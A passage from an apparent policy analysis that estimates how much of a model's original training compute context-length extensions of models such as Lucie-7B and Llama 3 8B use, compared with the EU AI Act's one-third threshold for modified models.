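The extension therefore used 0.24% of the original compute. An outsider would have to train Lucie on almost 690 billion tokens at 32K to use one third of the original compute. The next table shows the same calculation for other cases, assuming Llama 3 8B was originally trained on 15 trillion tokens at 8K.

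| Extension | FLOPs | Share of original compute |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, 5 billion tokens at 128K | 7.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.09% |
| Lucie-7B, 5 billion at 32K | 3.3 × 10²⁰ | 0.24% |
| Llama 3 8B, both ProLong stages | at most 1.2 × 10²² | at most 1.5% |
| Soofi S, 101 billion at 1M | 1.7 × 10²² | 3% |
| Llama 3 8B, 800 billion at 128K | 1.2 × 10²³ | 15% |
| Threshold | – | 33% |

Even a budget as large as Meta's would use less than half of what the rule allows for an 8B model. Choosing an adapter over continued pretraining hardly matters, since LoRA with full attention saves only 11% of the compute at 128K. The rule also doesn't account for how much an extension changes what a model can do. Extending the context from 8K to 128K tokens lets a model work with whole books, but it can take less than a thousandth of the original training compute.

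The Lucie and Soofi developers extended their own models, so the threshold wouldn't have applied to them anyway. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), another law firm's summary, explains that further training by the original provider counts as part of the same model's life, however much compute it uses. This matters for Apertus 1.5 8B, whose developers continued training on four trillion tokens after an original 15 trillion. The added training was 27% of the original by tokens and somewhat more by compute, which is close to the threshold that would apply to an outside developer. Most of it served other purposes, such as adding images and audio.

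An outsider could reach the limit more easily when the original model's training compute is unknown and cannot be estimated. According to the law firm Freshfields, the threshold is then a third of 10²³ FLOPs for ordinary general-purpose models and a third of 10²⁵ for those that pose systemic risks. An ordinary 8B model would reach the lower threshold after about 220 billion tokens at 128K, which would cost about $47,000 in H100 time at $2 per hour. A 70B model with the same dimensions as Llama 3 70B would reach it after about 36 billion tokens, which is well within the range of published extension budgets.
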